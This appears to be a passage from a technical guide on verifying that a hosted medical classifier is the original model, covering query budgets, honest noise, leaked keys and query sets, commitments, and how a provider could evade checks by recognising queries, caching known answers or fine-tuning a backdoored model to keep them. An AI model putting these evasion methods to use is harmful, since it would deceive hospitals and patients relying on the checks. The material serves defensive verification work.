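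Detectors trained on the original model's internal signals did far better. When the provider knew the method, they recognised between 96.1% and 100% of its queries on average, while flagging at most 4.8% of ordinary inputs. Hoque and colleagues then calculated how many queries a verifier would need to see ten mismatches with 95% probability:

| Queries | Number needed after filtering |
|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 221 |
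| PublicCheck | 4,082 |
| IBSF | 96,400 |
| Sensitive samples | 151,400 |
| SDBF | at least 708,000 |

This reverses the ranking that the methods' developers reported. The sensitive queries kept an advantage only when the provider had trained its detector on the wrong method. In the most favourable case, 66 PublicCheck queries were enough. Hoque and colleagues also tried to design queries that are harder to recognise, but the ones they produced changed label 7.19% of the time, compared with 7.10% for ordinary inputs. A hospital that suspects a provider of filtering should rely mainly on unmodified scans from its own archive.

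**Requiring a perfect match assumes that the answers are reproducible.** The bound covers only the chance of accepting an altered model. If the original model sometimes answers differently on other hardware, a verifier who requires a perfect match will also reject honest providers, and more queries make such rejections more likely.

Keeping the queries secret supports two of these conditions, because a provider that has never had the queries cannot train on them or match incoming requests against them.

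### Changes too rare to find

The bound applies to the distribution from which the laboratory draws its queries. If a change affects one input in a million, 459 queries have a 0.05% chance of including an affected input. A 99% chance would take about 4.6 million queries. A hospital that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year would need about 46 years to collect that many.

Aviation engineers ran into this limit long ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing a single copy until it first failed would take over a million years on average. Their argument applies to any system that testers judge only by its inputs and outputs, so a better way of drawing random inputs would not remove the limit.

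This may be tolerable for an accidental fault, because one that affects one scan in a million will reach this hospital about once in ten years. A backdoor is not tolerable, because whoever knows the trigger decides how often it appears. Ladkin describes a similar case in ordinary software. Some critical programs stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches them into a maintenance mode. The records that a maintainer gives a customer usually contain no such input. If the customer's use matches those records except for that combination, the program will fail in service despite its clean statistics.

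Many real backdoors are cruder than this. The ones Hoque and colleagues trained into their models also changed 6.44% of the answers to ordinary inputs, so 70 ordinary queries would expose one with 99% probability. But a provider with time and skill can reduce that side effect, and cryptographic constructions can make the affected inputs practically impossible to find by querying.

The verifier can detect rare changes with fewer queries if it knows where they would matter. Suppose that 1% of scans show a tumour and an altered model misses half of the tumours that the original found. Across all scans, ε is 0.5%, and exposing the model takes 919 queries. If the laboratory draws only from scans in which the original found a tumour, ε is 50% and seven queries are enough. A hospital can therefore set up separate checks for the findings it most fears missing, but it can't do this for a trigger it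 has never seen.

### Fewer queries, but only for some changes

Sensitive queries save effort by replacing ε in the formula with s, the probability that a query exposes the change. In one test, Le Merrer and Trédan queried a digit classifier carrying a backdoor. Ordinary images changed label about 5% of the time, and images of random black and white pixels about 45% of the time. Ten of the ordinary images would detect that backdoor in roughly 42% of checks, and ten of the random ones in over 99%. (No provider would mistake random pixels for an X-ray, though.)

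The saving depends on the change. The next table gives the number of queries needed for a 99% chance of at least one mismatch, calculated from label-change rates that Hoque and colleagues measured before any filtering:

| Change to the model | Ordinary inputs | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck | SDBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight fine-tuning of the last layer | 1,917 | about 46,000 | 185 | 20 |
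| Misclassifying one chosen input | 534 | 23 | 80 | 22 |
| Backdoor | 70 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Flipping up to five bits in the weights | 196 | about 15,000 | 16 | 8 |
| Quantization | 20 | 23 | 7 | 5 |
| Pruning | 38 | 46 | 9 | 5 |

Sensitive samples were worse than ordinary inputs at detecting four of the six changes, including last-layer fine-tuning. A verifier who had planned for backdoors and sent 13 sensitive samples would almost certainly miss the fine-tuned model.

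SDBF did well throughout, but even its measured detection rates differ widely between studies. Its developers reported a 91.4% detection rate for last-layer fine-tuning, at which two queries would be enough. Hoque and colleagues measured 21.4%, which would require 20. They wrote their own version of SDBF and averaged over more models and datasets. They also stopped fine-tuning as soon as a single test prediction changed, so their altered models were probably closer to the original.

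The table is also somewhat optimistic because it uses averages. Suppose that half of altered models change 40% of the queries' labels and the other half change 2%. A laboratory using the average, 21%, would send 20 queries, but models in the second half pass 20 queries two times in three. The laboratory should instead choose n based on the hardest-to-detect altered model it wants to catch.

Some changes are too small for any of these queries to detect. Le Merrer and Trédan compressed the digit classifier by setting its smallest weights to zero, zeroing more of them at each step. At one step its accuracy had changed by 0.02%, so some answers had changed, but neither 100 ordinary images nor 100 sensitive ones revealed it. One step earlier, even the accuracy on the 10,000 test images was the same as the original model's.

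A pass on sensitive queries also supports a narrower conclusion. If 459 SDBF queries all match, the verifier can conclude only that the deployed model's answers have changed on fewer than about 1% of SDBF queries. The same limit applies to patients' scans only if the change disturbs SDBF queries more than scans, which nobody can guarantee for an untested kind of change. The verifier doesn't need this assumption when the queries are randomly drawn scans.

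### How many mismatches to allow

Rejecting a model after a single mismatch is safe only if honest answers never vary, which seems close to true with full 32-bit arithmetic. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted five public models with several software tools, and none of the 34 strict 32-bit conversions changed an answer on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) also reports no changed decisions under strict 32-bit arithmetic in its tests on tabular data.

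Faster, lower-precision arithmetic changes some of a model's answers. Rane found that up to 0.11% of answers changed with a reduced-precision format that one tool switches on by default, and up to 0.33% with 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, conversions that kept the model's accuracy still changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of answers. At that precision, answers also depend on the chip. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit image classifier on different processors. Two processors gave identical answers to 1,000 images when they used the same low-level integer routines, but matched on only 958 to 965 when they did not.

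Noise can arise before the model runs. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), the same classifier on five phones gave inconsistent answers for 0.64% of images, probably because the phones decoded JPEG files differently. The inconsistencies disappeared with PNG files, which lose no information.

Suppose, then, that honest noise flips 0.5% of answers. An honest provider would pass 459 queries without a mismatch only 10% of the time. The obvious remedy is to accept up to c mismatches. If each answer mismatches independently with probability q, the number of mismatches M follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of acceptance is

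$$\Pr(M\le c)=\sum_{j=0}^{c}\binom{n}{j}q^j(1-q)^{n-j}$$

For the honest provider, q is 0.5%. For a model that truly differs on 1% of inputs and has the same noise, q is about 1.5%. With 459 queries, the two error rates are:

| Mismatches allowed | Honest provider rejected | Altered model accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 18% |
| 6 | 0.9% | 47% |

No row is acceptable. Raising c reduces one error but increases the other, and reducing both takes more queries. With 2,050 queries and up to 18 mismatches allowed, each error falls to about 0.9%. Noise of 0.5% has more than quadrupled the number of queries the check needs.

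A test that uses sensitive queries needs fewer of them, but these queries amplify noise as well as tampering. Rane picked the 200 images on which one model was least decided. An 8-bit conversion changed 51 of those answers, compared with 10 of 200 random ones. If an honest provider's mismatch rate also rises fivefold on a laboratory's sensitive queries, from 0.5% to 2.5%, and an altered model changes 21% of the answers, a test of 50 queries that allows up to four mismatches would reject the honest provider 0.8% of the time and accept the altered model 1.2% of the time. That is still far fewer than 2,050 queries, as long as the provider cannot recognise them.

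It is better to remove the noise where possible. The contract can fix the arithmetic precision, and the laboratory can send lossless image files and record the expected answers on the same kind of hardware the provider uses. Repeating a query does not help much, since rounding differences tend to recur. In *Same Model, Different People*, a second run changed exactly the same decisions as the first.

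A trial that finds no changes in 7,854 images is still consistent, at the 95% level, with a true noise rate of up to 0.04%. At that rate, an honest provider would fail a strict check of 459 queries about one time in six. After a single mismatch, the laboratory might therefore send a fresh query set before it accuses anyone.

Any allowance for noise also lets a dishonest provider change some answers and still pass. If its servers are noise-free, it can change 0.5% of the answers and produce as many mismatches, on average, as the honest but noisy provider the laboratory designed the rule for. The laboratory can't tell the two apart by counting mismatches, even if it sends more queries.

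## What a leaked key or query set gives away, and how to limit it

A secret query stops being secret once the verifier uses it, because the provider has to receive it to answer it. Each check therefore reveals some of the secret that later checks may depend on.

The provider may not know at first which of the day's requests were secret queries, but it can store them all. If the hospital sends one of the images again next month, the repeat stands out, because a real patient's X-ray hardly ever arrives twice as exactly the same file. The hospital gives away more if it accuses the provider of a wrong answer, because it has to say which image it means.

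### Four kinds of leak

The mildest leak is of the method, and a verifier should assume that it has already happened. Research groups publish their procedures, and a provider can also learn a verifier's habits, such as sending ten images in a row on the first Monday of the month. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) cites reports that some Fiat diesel engines switched off their emission controls after 22 minutes, just longer than the 20-minute German emissions test. Hoque and colleagues found that a provider can sometimes recognise sensitive queries even if they haven't leaked, which can make ordinary inputs the better choice.

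A leak of past queries does not undermine the checks that used them, as long as the provider first saw the queries when it had to answer them. The harm to later checks depends on how closely new queries resemble old ones. Bai and colleagues gave an adversary 1,000 IBSF queries. The adversary's altered model gave the expected answer to all of them, but fresh IBSF queries detected it only about 10% less often than before. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on sensitive samples and got a much worse result. After 1,000 samples per class had leaked, the altered model passed more than 80% of fresh samples, which detected tampering about as well as randomly chosen training images did.

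Wang and colleagues report that the same kind of attack compromised less than 2% of fresh queries from their own method, PublicCheck. That figure presumably counts only the queries the attack newly disabled, since a single PublicCheck query had missed 43% of compressed CIFAR-10 models without any attack. A leaked set of IBSF or PublicCheck queries therefore reveals little about other queries, but a leaked set of sensitive samples reveals much of what the verifier will generate next.

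Theft of the unused queries is more serious. If a laboratory generates query images in advance and the provider copies them before they are sent, the provider knows the content of every check that will use them. Checks that the model passed before the theft still count.

A leaked key can be worse still, because the derivation is deterministic and anyone with the key can compute the seeds for any check number. If the provider also has the source images, it can rebuild every query set made under that key, including ones the laboratory has not yet generated. Making a new pool with the same key does not help. A leaked query set, by contrast, does not reveal the key or any other seed.

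A leaked key does less damage if the source images are private scans. A provider with only the key learns that the next check starts from scan number 4,117 but does not have the scan. The laboratory should therefore store the key and the source images on separate systems, so that a single break-in does not expose both.

### What a partial leak costs

Suppose the provider knows a share λ of the queries that the laboratory might send, and its altered model answers those as expected. The other queries have sensitivity s. A randomly chosen query exposes the model only if it is unknown to the provider, which has probability 1 − λ, and if its answer has also changed, which has probability s. The chance of exposure per query is (1 − λ)s, so the chance that n independent queries detect the model falls from 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ to

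$$1-\bigl(1-(1-\lambda)s\bigr)^n$$

With s at 0.5 and ten queries, the effect is small at first and then severe:

| Share known to the provider (λ) | Detection with 10 queries | Queries needed for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 7 |
| 50% | 94.4% | 17 |
| 80% | 65.1% | 44 |
| 90% | 40.1% | 90 |
| 99% | 4.9% | 919 |
| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

If 90% of the queries have leaked, about a third of checks will draw all ten queries from the leaked ones, and those checks cannot detect anything. A laboratory could leave out the leaked queries if it knew which they were, but it usually doesn't, which is why the formula matters.

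At λ = 1, passing the test gives no evidence about how the model behaves on other inputs. Buchsbaum and colleagues prove this for any finite test on an unlimited range of inputs.

The formula assumes that the unknown queries keep their full sensitivity. The sensitive-sample result shows that they may not, in which case s must be lowered too. If each fresh query detects an altered model 20% of the time instead of 50%, a completely unseen set needs 21 queries for a 99% chance of detection.

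Reusing queries raises λ gradually. Take a pool of N queries from which each check draws n at random. After t checks, the expected share that the provider has received is

$$\lambda_t=1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^t$$

With a pool of 1,000 queries and ten used per check, the provider has received 63% of the pool after 100 checks and 90% after 230. A hospital that checks once a week would take more than four years to reveal 90%. If 230 hospitals buy the same service and share a pool, they reveal 90% in a single round of checks.

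*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) proposes this kind of reuse for ownership checks on language models. It generates a pool of queries once, draws a different subset for each verification and treats the verifications as independent. The draws are independent, but the verifications are too only if the operator of the suspect model ignores the queries it has already received. This assumption is unsafe for an integrity check, where the provider may be dishonest.

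### Using each query once

The first rule of handling is to send each query to the provider only once, counting all its customers together.

Trial runs on the live service also use up queries by revealing them to the provider, so the laboratory should run these trials on its own machines. For the same reason, it should not ask the provider's staff to record the expected answers.

Source images need the same care, since any scan that a doctor has already sent for diagnosis is in the provider's logs.

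Generating queries shortly before sending them also helps. A set that exists for two days gives a thief less time to steal it than one that sits on a server for a year, and it leaves the provider little time to train a model to reproduce the stolen answers. The laboratory can then spread the queries through ordinary traffic, at irregular times and from more than one account.

### Keys that limit a theft

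Replacing the key regularly limits what a thief can get from it, but the common ways of doing this protect different periods.

One method is a one-way update. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, study how to limit the damage when someone steals a secret key. Their central tool is a generator that produces an output and a new internal state at each step. Applied to queries, it could work like this:

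$$q_t=F_{k_t}(\text{queries}),\qquad k_{t+1}=F_{k_t}(\text{next})$$

Here q_t is the key for the queries in period t. The laboratory uses it, computes the next state and erases the old one. Nobody can run F backwards, so a thief who breaks in during June cannot recover the keys for January to May. The thief can still compute the keys for July and every later month.

For a hospital, this mostly protects the queries sent before June, which the provider has already received, while the hospital needs the later ones to stay secret. The method does protect earlier queries that were generated but never sent, as long as the laboratory keeps the files elsewhere. Bellare and Yee apply the same idea to access logs, using a message authentication code, a keyed checksum that shows whether anyone has changed an entry. Because the key evolves, an intruder who steals today's key cannot forge last month's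 entries. A laboratory could protect its log of answers in the same way, so that a pass recorded in March remains credible after a break-in in June.

*Key Regression* has the opposite property. It is a method for groups whose members may be evicted, and someone who holds the state for one period can derive all earlier keys but no later ones. In a simple version, the owner draws the last state first and hashes it repeatedly to get the earlier ones:

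$$z_{t-1}=H(z_t)$$

The owner releases the states in the opposite order, from earliest to latest, and derives each period's query key from that period's state. If the test laboratory keeps the final state offline and gives a travelling auditor only this year's state, someone who steals the auditor's laptop can work out the queries for this year and earlier years, but not next year's.

The laboratory can protect both sides by keeping a master key K offline and computing a separate key for each period, k_t = F_K(t). Someone who steals one period key cannot compute the master key or any other period key. Alternatively, the laboratory can draw a new random key for every check.

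| Arrangement | Earlier sets after theft of the working key | Later sets | What the laboratory must still protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed key | Exposed | Exposed | Nothing left to protect |
| One-way update | Safe | Exposed | No old states may survive in backups |
| Key regression | Exposed | Safe | The final state |
| Period keys from a master | Safe | Safe | The master key |
| New random key each time | Safe | Safe | Archived keys, until their queries are retired |

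New random keys are the best default for a hospital's checks because a key can't be stolen before it is generated. A master key is more convenient for a laboratory that checks many models and wants to reproduce old query sets from one backup, but a thief could use it to reproduce every query set.

### Separate keys for separate auditors

If two auditors use the same key, a leak from either exposes the queries of both. With separate keys, a careless or bribed auditor exposes only one set of queries, and an auditor who has to reveal a key in court does not compromise a colleague's. Separate keys also help trace a leak. If the deployed model gives all the expected answers to one auditor's queries but fails another's, the first auditor's queries probably leaked.

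The laboratory can derive these keys from a master key too. *Recommendation for Key Derivation Using Pseudorandom Functions* (Chen, 2022), published by NIST, the US standards institute, describes how. The inputs include a label for the derived key's purpose and a context that can identify the parties who will use it. The laboratory might put "integrity queries" in the label, and the auditor, the hospital and the period in the context. If an auditor loses a key, the laboratory can derive it again.

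Chen's guidance includes an optional zero byte between fields of variable length. If the laboratory leaves it out and just joins the numbers, version 1 with check 12 gives the same string as version 11 with check 2. The two checks would then have the same seeds, and the laboratory might reuse queries without noticing.

The choice of function also matters. Chen approves HMAC, CMAC and KMAC, and covers the same three in the 2024 update, but generally prefers HMAC or KMAC. With CMAC, someone who knows the master key and can choose enough of the input may be able to force part of the output to a value fixed in advance. A corrupt auditor might use this to steer the seeds towards queries already agreed with the provider.

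The laboratory also has to send keys to the auditors. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected, and that both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

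Post-quantum standards mainly replace the public-key methods that computers use to agree on keys over a network. A verifier is therefore more likely to be exposed when sending the key than when deriving seeds from it with HMAC, because someone could record an encrypted transfer now and decrypt it later. This matters little for ten queries that the hospital will use tomorrow, but a master key meant to last ten years should be carried by hand or sent under post-quantum encryption. The laboratory should also note which function produced each query set, so that it can replace the function without losing track of old results.

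### Fixing the expected answers in advance

If a check ends in a mismatch, the provider can claim that the laboratory changed the expected answer afterwards. A commitment rules this out. Before the check, the laboratory computes a hash for each query:

$$c_i=H(r_i\,\|\,x_i\,\|\,y_i)$$

Here xᵢ is the image file, yᵢ is the original model's answer and rᵢ is a long random value. The laboratory deposits the hashes with the regulator or publishes them with a date. To settle a dispute, it reveals rᵢ, xᵢ and yᵢ, and anyone can recompute the hash. The laboratory cannot find a different answer that gives the same hash.

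The random value rᵢ prevents the provider from working out the queries from the commitment. If the queries were unmodified images from a public set of 1,000 and the hashes didn't include rᵢ, the provider could hash every image together with the original model's answer and see which hashes match the published ones. It would then know the whole query set before the check.

If the laboratory commits to each query separately, it can reveal one disputed image and keep the others secret. The commitment shows only that the answer was fixed before the check. To show that the answer came from the original model, an arbiter needs to run the image again on a sealed copy of that model.

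### Queries held in reserve

The laboratory should hold some queries in reserve until it suspects a leak. It generates them with the same method as the rest, but from a different key and different source images, and stores them on a separate system so that a thief who copies the main pool does not also get the reserve.

The reserved queries measure how much damage the leak has done. Suppose someone may have copied the unused pool. The laboratory mixes 50 queries from that pool with 50 reserved ones and sends all 100. If the reserved queries produce 12 mismatches and the pool queries produce none, the provider has almost certainly used the stolen pool. If both groups were equally likely to produce mismatches, all 12 would fall among the reserved queries less than once in 8,000 trials.

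Similar mismatch rates in the two groups would suggest that the deployed model has changed but was not trained on the stolen queries. If all 100 answers match, the deployed model may be the original, or the reserve may have leaked too. A laboratory can rule out the second explanation by generating a few more queries on the spot with a new key.

The leak test by Bai and colleagues shows the value of keeping some queries in reserve. A laboratory with only the leaked set would have accepted a model that it could have detected with reserve queries. If the queries had been sensitive samples, the reserve would also have lost most of its power to detect the model, and the laboratory would need a larger reserve.

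Sending reserved queries uses them up, so the reserve should contain enough for at least one full check. A full check takes the number of queries the laboratory calculated for the hardest-to-detect change it wants to catch.

### After a suspected leak

What the laboratory has to replace depends on what it lost:

| What leaked | Results now in doubt | What to replace |
|---|---|---|
| The method | None, if the laboratory planned for it | Predictable habits, such as fixed dates |
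| Queries already sent | Any later check that reused them | Those queries and close variants of them |
| The unused pool | Checks that drew on it after the theft | The whole pool, preferably with new source images |
| The key | Checks made with it after the theft | The key and every unsent query derived from it |

The date of a theft is often uncertain. If the laboratory finds in September that someone may have copied its key since April, it should disregard every pass since April that relied on that key. A mismatch from those months is still evidence of a change, because knowing the queries can only help a provider pass.

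The new key has to be random. A one-way update of the stolen key would not help, because the thief can compute the same update. If the provider may have the source images too, the laboratory also needs new images.

The laboratory should also run the new check before telling the provider about the suspected theft. Once warned, a provider that has switched models can restore the original and pass honestly, and the hospital won't learn which model was used over the summer. If the hospital has kept the provider's answers to its patients' scans from that period, the laboratory can still investigate by running a sample of those scans through the original model and comparing the answers.

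Some thefts leave no trace, and a provider that uses a stolen key well will pass verification. The laboratory should therefore replace keys on a schedule, whether or not it suspects a theft.

### Fresh, one-time and secure tests

Buchsbaum and colleagues compare three ways to stop a seller from fitting a product to its test. They write about buying AI systems, where the seller submits a model and the test measures its quality, so their costs and guarantees need some adapting to apply to a hospital checking a live service.

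A random test is new for each model and is generated only after the seller submits the model. Buchsbaum and colleagues consider this safe but expensive. To test a pedestrian detector, for example, people have to create and label every scene. An integrity check avoids most of that expense because the original model supplies the expected answers. Running that model on 459 scans takes little compute, and no radiologist has to read them. Expense, the main objection to random quality tests, therefore matters little for integrity checks.

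A one-time test, such as the American college entrance exam, the SAT, goes to everyone on the same date and is then retired. In 2017 the SAT's organisers tested 1.8 million students with seven versions of the exam. A regulator could similarly send one query set to 20 providers that host the same approved classifier, but it would have to reach them all at nearly the same time, and they would have to answer before they could share information about the queries.

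Testing many models at once also makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. Buchsbaum and colleagues mention the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of models. To keep the chance that any of 20 altered models passes below 1%, each one may have only a 0.05% chance. For models that differ from the original on 1% of scans, this raises the number of queries from 459 to 757, a modest increase for checking 20 providers with one set.

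A secure test uses secure multi-party computation to keep the questions hidden even while the model answers them. These cryptographic protocols let several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. The buyer contributes the test, the seller contributes the model, and they learn only the score. In principle, the buyer can then reuse the test.

The scores still reveal a little about the test, because a seller who submits many slightly different models can learn something from which ones pass. Researchers face the same problem when they repeatedly evaluate models on one held-out dataset, and Buchsbaum and colleagues adapt a solution from that field. They add random noise to the score and report only "pass" or "fail". They prove that n test cases can then test about n² models, up to logarithmic factors, even if the seller designs each model in response to earlier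 results.

The guarantee requires a very large n. Suppose the buyer wants to distinguish models ten percentage points above the threshold from models ten points below it, with a 90% probability of being right about every model. The theorem's formulas then give about six million test cases. A less cautious analysis might need far fewer, but the squared growth is still a problem for a hospital with only a few thousand spare scans.

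Speed is another obstacle. Buchsbaum and colleagues tried secure computation, without the added noise, on a model of 32 small decision trees that predicts returns on loans. Applying the model took 15.4 seconds on three servers, with about 125 megabytes of traffic between each server and the others. They report that the time grows in proportion to the size of the model and the data. ResNet50, an ordinary image classifier, is much larger, with 25.6 million weights.

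The hospital faces a more basic problem, because the provider would have to take part in the computation and could enter the original model there while using a different one to read patients' scans. A secure test checks only the submitted model, so linking that model to the live service requires other evidence, such as cryptographic proofs or hardware attestation.

The random test, by contrast, can be set up so that there is nothing useful to steal. The hospital sends its patients' scans to the provider as usual and keeps the answers. At the end of the month, the laboratory draws a random sample of those scans and runs the original model on them. The provider answered before the laboratory drew the sample, so no stolen key or pool could have revealed it, and every query was a real request. The usual bound for randomly drawn scans therefore applies even if the provider has stolen all the laboratory's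 keys.

This check requires the laboratory to have permission to see patients' scans and continued access to the original model. It finds a problem only after the provider has used the altered model on patients, and it will probably miss a rare change, as would any check that uses a sample of ordinary scans. For common changes, though, it is the check least vulnerable to a leak.

### Who should be able to run a check

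So far, one laboratory has held the secrets, and Wang and colleagues argue that this leaves too many people dependent on someone else's word. In what they call private verification, only parties with privileged access to the model, such as its developer, can run a check. Customers have to trust the reported result, and a provider that runs the checking service can profit from reporting a false one. Wang and colleagues want any customer to be able to check the model, which would also relieve the developer of the work.

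The proposal is public in the sense that anyone can take part, but the queries stay secret until somebody needs them. The trusted server holds a large pool of queries and gives each paying customer a small set, about seven in the experiments. If the server published the whole pool in advance, λ would be 1 for everybody.

This arrangement makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognize checks by the account they come from. The provider could watch for the account of a single laboratory that ran all the checks, but it has no particular account to watch if any of 5,000 hospitals might be checking on any day.

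Generating enough queries is feasible. If 5,000 hospitals each ran a monthly check of seven queries, they would use 420,000 queries a year. At the speeds that Bai and colleagues measured on ImageNet, one graphics processor would need about 19 days to make that many with IBSF and about 83 days with PublicCheck. Finding enough different source images would be harder, and how well both methods resist leaks depends partly on that variety.

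The paywall offers limited protection. Wang and colleagues suggest a budget such as ten checks a day for each client. At five queries per check, a provider posing as one customer could collect 10,000 queries in 200 days. For a ten-class model, that is 1,000 queries per class, which was enough to make most fresh sensitive samples useless. A provider that hosts the model also receives every other customer's queries without paying for them.

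PublicCheck's own queries were harder to evade in these tests. Wang and colleagues considered an adversary that had stolen the data behind the query generator and built a substitute generator from it. After training with 2,000 queries from the substitute, the altered model evaded less than 1% of the genuine ones. But the researchers did not study attacks on the distribution of session keys or the abuse of compromised accounts to generate queries. Their results therefore give little evidence of how well the server would protect its secrets in practice, and a central server that supplies thousands of hospitals would be a valuable target.

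A laboratory can get some of the benefits of openness by publishing each query set after the check, together with the values that open its commitments. Anyone with access to the original model can then verify the expected answers, and the provider can contest them. Publication reveals little more to the provider, which has already received the images, though it confirms which requests were queries. Judging by the leak test, publishing 1,000 old IBSF queries would lower the detection rate of later ones by about a tenth. A laboratory that uses sensitive samples should keep its old sets private.

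## Why a model can change while its known answers stay the same

A provider that has obtained some of the queries still needs a model that gives the expected answers to them and behaves differently elsewhere. Targeted adversarial fine-tuning is further training that aims to produce such a model. Let x₁ to xₙ be the known queries, and let T be the distribution of inputs on which the attacker wants different answers. Starting from the original model f, the attacker looks for an altered model g that satisfies

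$$g(x_i)=f(x_i)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,n,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim T}[g(x)\neq f(x)]\ge\tau$$

where τ is the share of answers on T that should change. T might be scans that carry a trigger, or all scans with a small tumour. The attacker usually also wants g to stay accurate on other scans, so that doctors notice nothing. A provider that only wants to save money has no particular T in mind. It wants a cheaper g and accepts whatever other changes come with it, as long as the known answers stay the same. If the pass rule allows c mismatches, g can break up to c of the n equations.

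A crude program can nearly always preserve the known answers while the model changes. It stores the known images with their answers, returns the stored answer when one of those images arrives, and sends everything else to a different model. A provider that runs its own servers can do this without any training. Fine-tuning is more useful to an intruder who can replace the model file but not the software around it. It also helps a provider that expects new queries resembling the leaked ones, because a trained network usually gives similar images the same answer, while a stored list fails if even one pixel differs.

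### A linear example

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and answers "positive" if the total score is above zero. Suppose the original weights are (1, 1, 0), the altered weights are (1, 1, −5), and the provider knows two queries:

| Input | Original score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), known query | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0), known query | 1 | 1 |
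| (1, 1, 1), target | 2 | −3 |
| (0, 0.5, 0.5), fresh query | 0.5 | −2 |

The known queries cannot distinguish the two models, even if the service returns exact scores. The models give opposite answers on the target. The fresh query exposes the change, even with label-only access, because its third value isn't zero. Another unseen query, (0.5, 0.5, 0), would not expose it, because both models give it a score of 1. Secrecy helps only if the secret queries differ from the known ones in a direction along which the provider has changed the model.

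The same reasoning works for any linear layer. If w is the vector of original weights and Δ is the change, the known scores stay the same as long as

$$\Delta\cdot x_i=0\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n$$

Each query that is not a combination of the others removes one direction in which Δ can point. If the layer has d inputs, n such queries leave d − n directions free for each output. The last layer of ResNet50 takes 2,048 features from each image, so ten known queries leave 2,038 free directions per class, and 459 leave 1,589.

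These counts can overstate what the provider gains. The provider can use a free direction to change answers on scans only if the scans' features vary in that direction. If they vary mainly in 50 directions, 50 queries that cover those directions and return exact scores determine most of what the layer does with ordinary scans. Whoever designs a trigger can still use the other directions, because the trigger can be unlike any scan in the archive.

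Fixing labels constrains the weights less than fixing scores. In the example, label-only queries require only that the first two weights stay above zero. The weights (3, 0.1, −5) would also pass, so the provider can move all three. More generally, a "positive" answer on x survives any change for which

$$\Delta\cdot x>-\,w\cdot x$$

If the original score w·x is 100, the provider can lower it by almost 100 without changing the label. If it is 0.01, any change that lowers the score by more than 0.01 flips the label. The provider can still raise the score by any amount, so the tightest constraint comes from a pair of queries close to the boundary, one on each side.

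Suppose a linear rule answers "positive" when x₁ + 2x₂ is above 4. Its boundary crosses the first axis at 4 and the second at 2. The verifier sends four queries, (3.9, 0), (4.1, 0), (0, 1.9) and (0, 2.1), and the provider knows all of them. The boundary of any linear rule that gives the expected answers must cross the first axis between 3.9 and 4.1 and the second between 1.9 and 2.1, so the provider can hardly change the rule. If the four queries were instead at (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), far from the boundary, it could cross each axis anywhere between 0 and 10 without changing the answers.

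In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) use this property to audit a linear classifier that the auditor has never seen. They find where the boundary crosses each axis by binary search, which takes a number of label queries proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. A verifier who has the original model already knows these crossing points. If the boundary crosses every axis, two queries per axis are enough to determine the boundary, and leaking those queries does no harm as long as the deployed model is also linear.

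### What changes in a deep network

The four queries work so well because the boundary they test is a straight line. A deep network's boundary can bend, so the provider may be able to hold it in place near the known queries and move it elsewhere. Boundary queries therefore constrain a deep network much more strongly nearby than far away. How far this constraint extends depends on how sharply the boundary can bend between two queries, which takes an experiment to find out. In the leak test on IBSF, fresh queries kept most of their power after 1,000 others had leaked, so the boundary had evidently moved in many places that the known queries did not constrain.

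The large number of weights also helps the provider. When the weights change slightly, each score changes by roughly its gradient multiplied by that change, so keeping a known score fixed again adds at most one linear equation. A thousand-class ResNet50 returns 1,000 scores per image, so 459 known queries add at most 459,000 equations. The network has 25.6 million weights, which leaves more than 25 million independent directions in which small weight changes keep the known scores roughly the same.

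If a neuron outputs zero on every known query, the provider can change its outgoing weights by any amount and every known answer will stay exactly the same. Queries that activate more neurons, like the sensitive samples that He and colleagues selected, leave fewer weights that can be changed this way.

Every image passes through a network's early layers, so most changes there affect how the network processes all images, including the known queries. The later layers then have to compensate to keep the known answers the same. A small network with many known answers to preserve may not have enough capacity for this, and the attempt could make it less accurate on ordinary scans. A provider that wants a heavily compressed model is more likely to have this problem than one that wants to alter a large model in a few places.

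Large networks can memorise thousands of separate answers without learning anything that applies to new inputs. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a special reply to number sequences that met a secret arithmetic condition. In one version, the condition was too hard to learn from examples. With 10,000 triggering sequences in the training data, the models classified 82% to 87% of the training sequences correctly but only 50% to 51% of new ones, no better than guessing.

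An 87% match would fail a strict pass rule. But matching the answers is easier for the provider than it was for those models, because the provider starts with a network that already gives all the expected answers and only has to keep them.

### Audits that resist manipulation

Fairness auditors face much the same problem. When a regulator tests whether a company's model treats two groups equally, the company sees the test inputs and can then deploy a different model that gives the same answers to them. Models do change around audits. Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper on deceptive providers cites a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

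Yan and Zhang turned this into a mathematical problem. Let H be the set of models the company might use, h the model it shows the auditor, and S the set of inputs the auditor queries. The models that the company can switch to without contradicting itself form the version space:

$$H(h,S)=\{h'\in H:\ h'(x)=h(x)\text{ for all }x\in S\}$$

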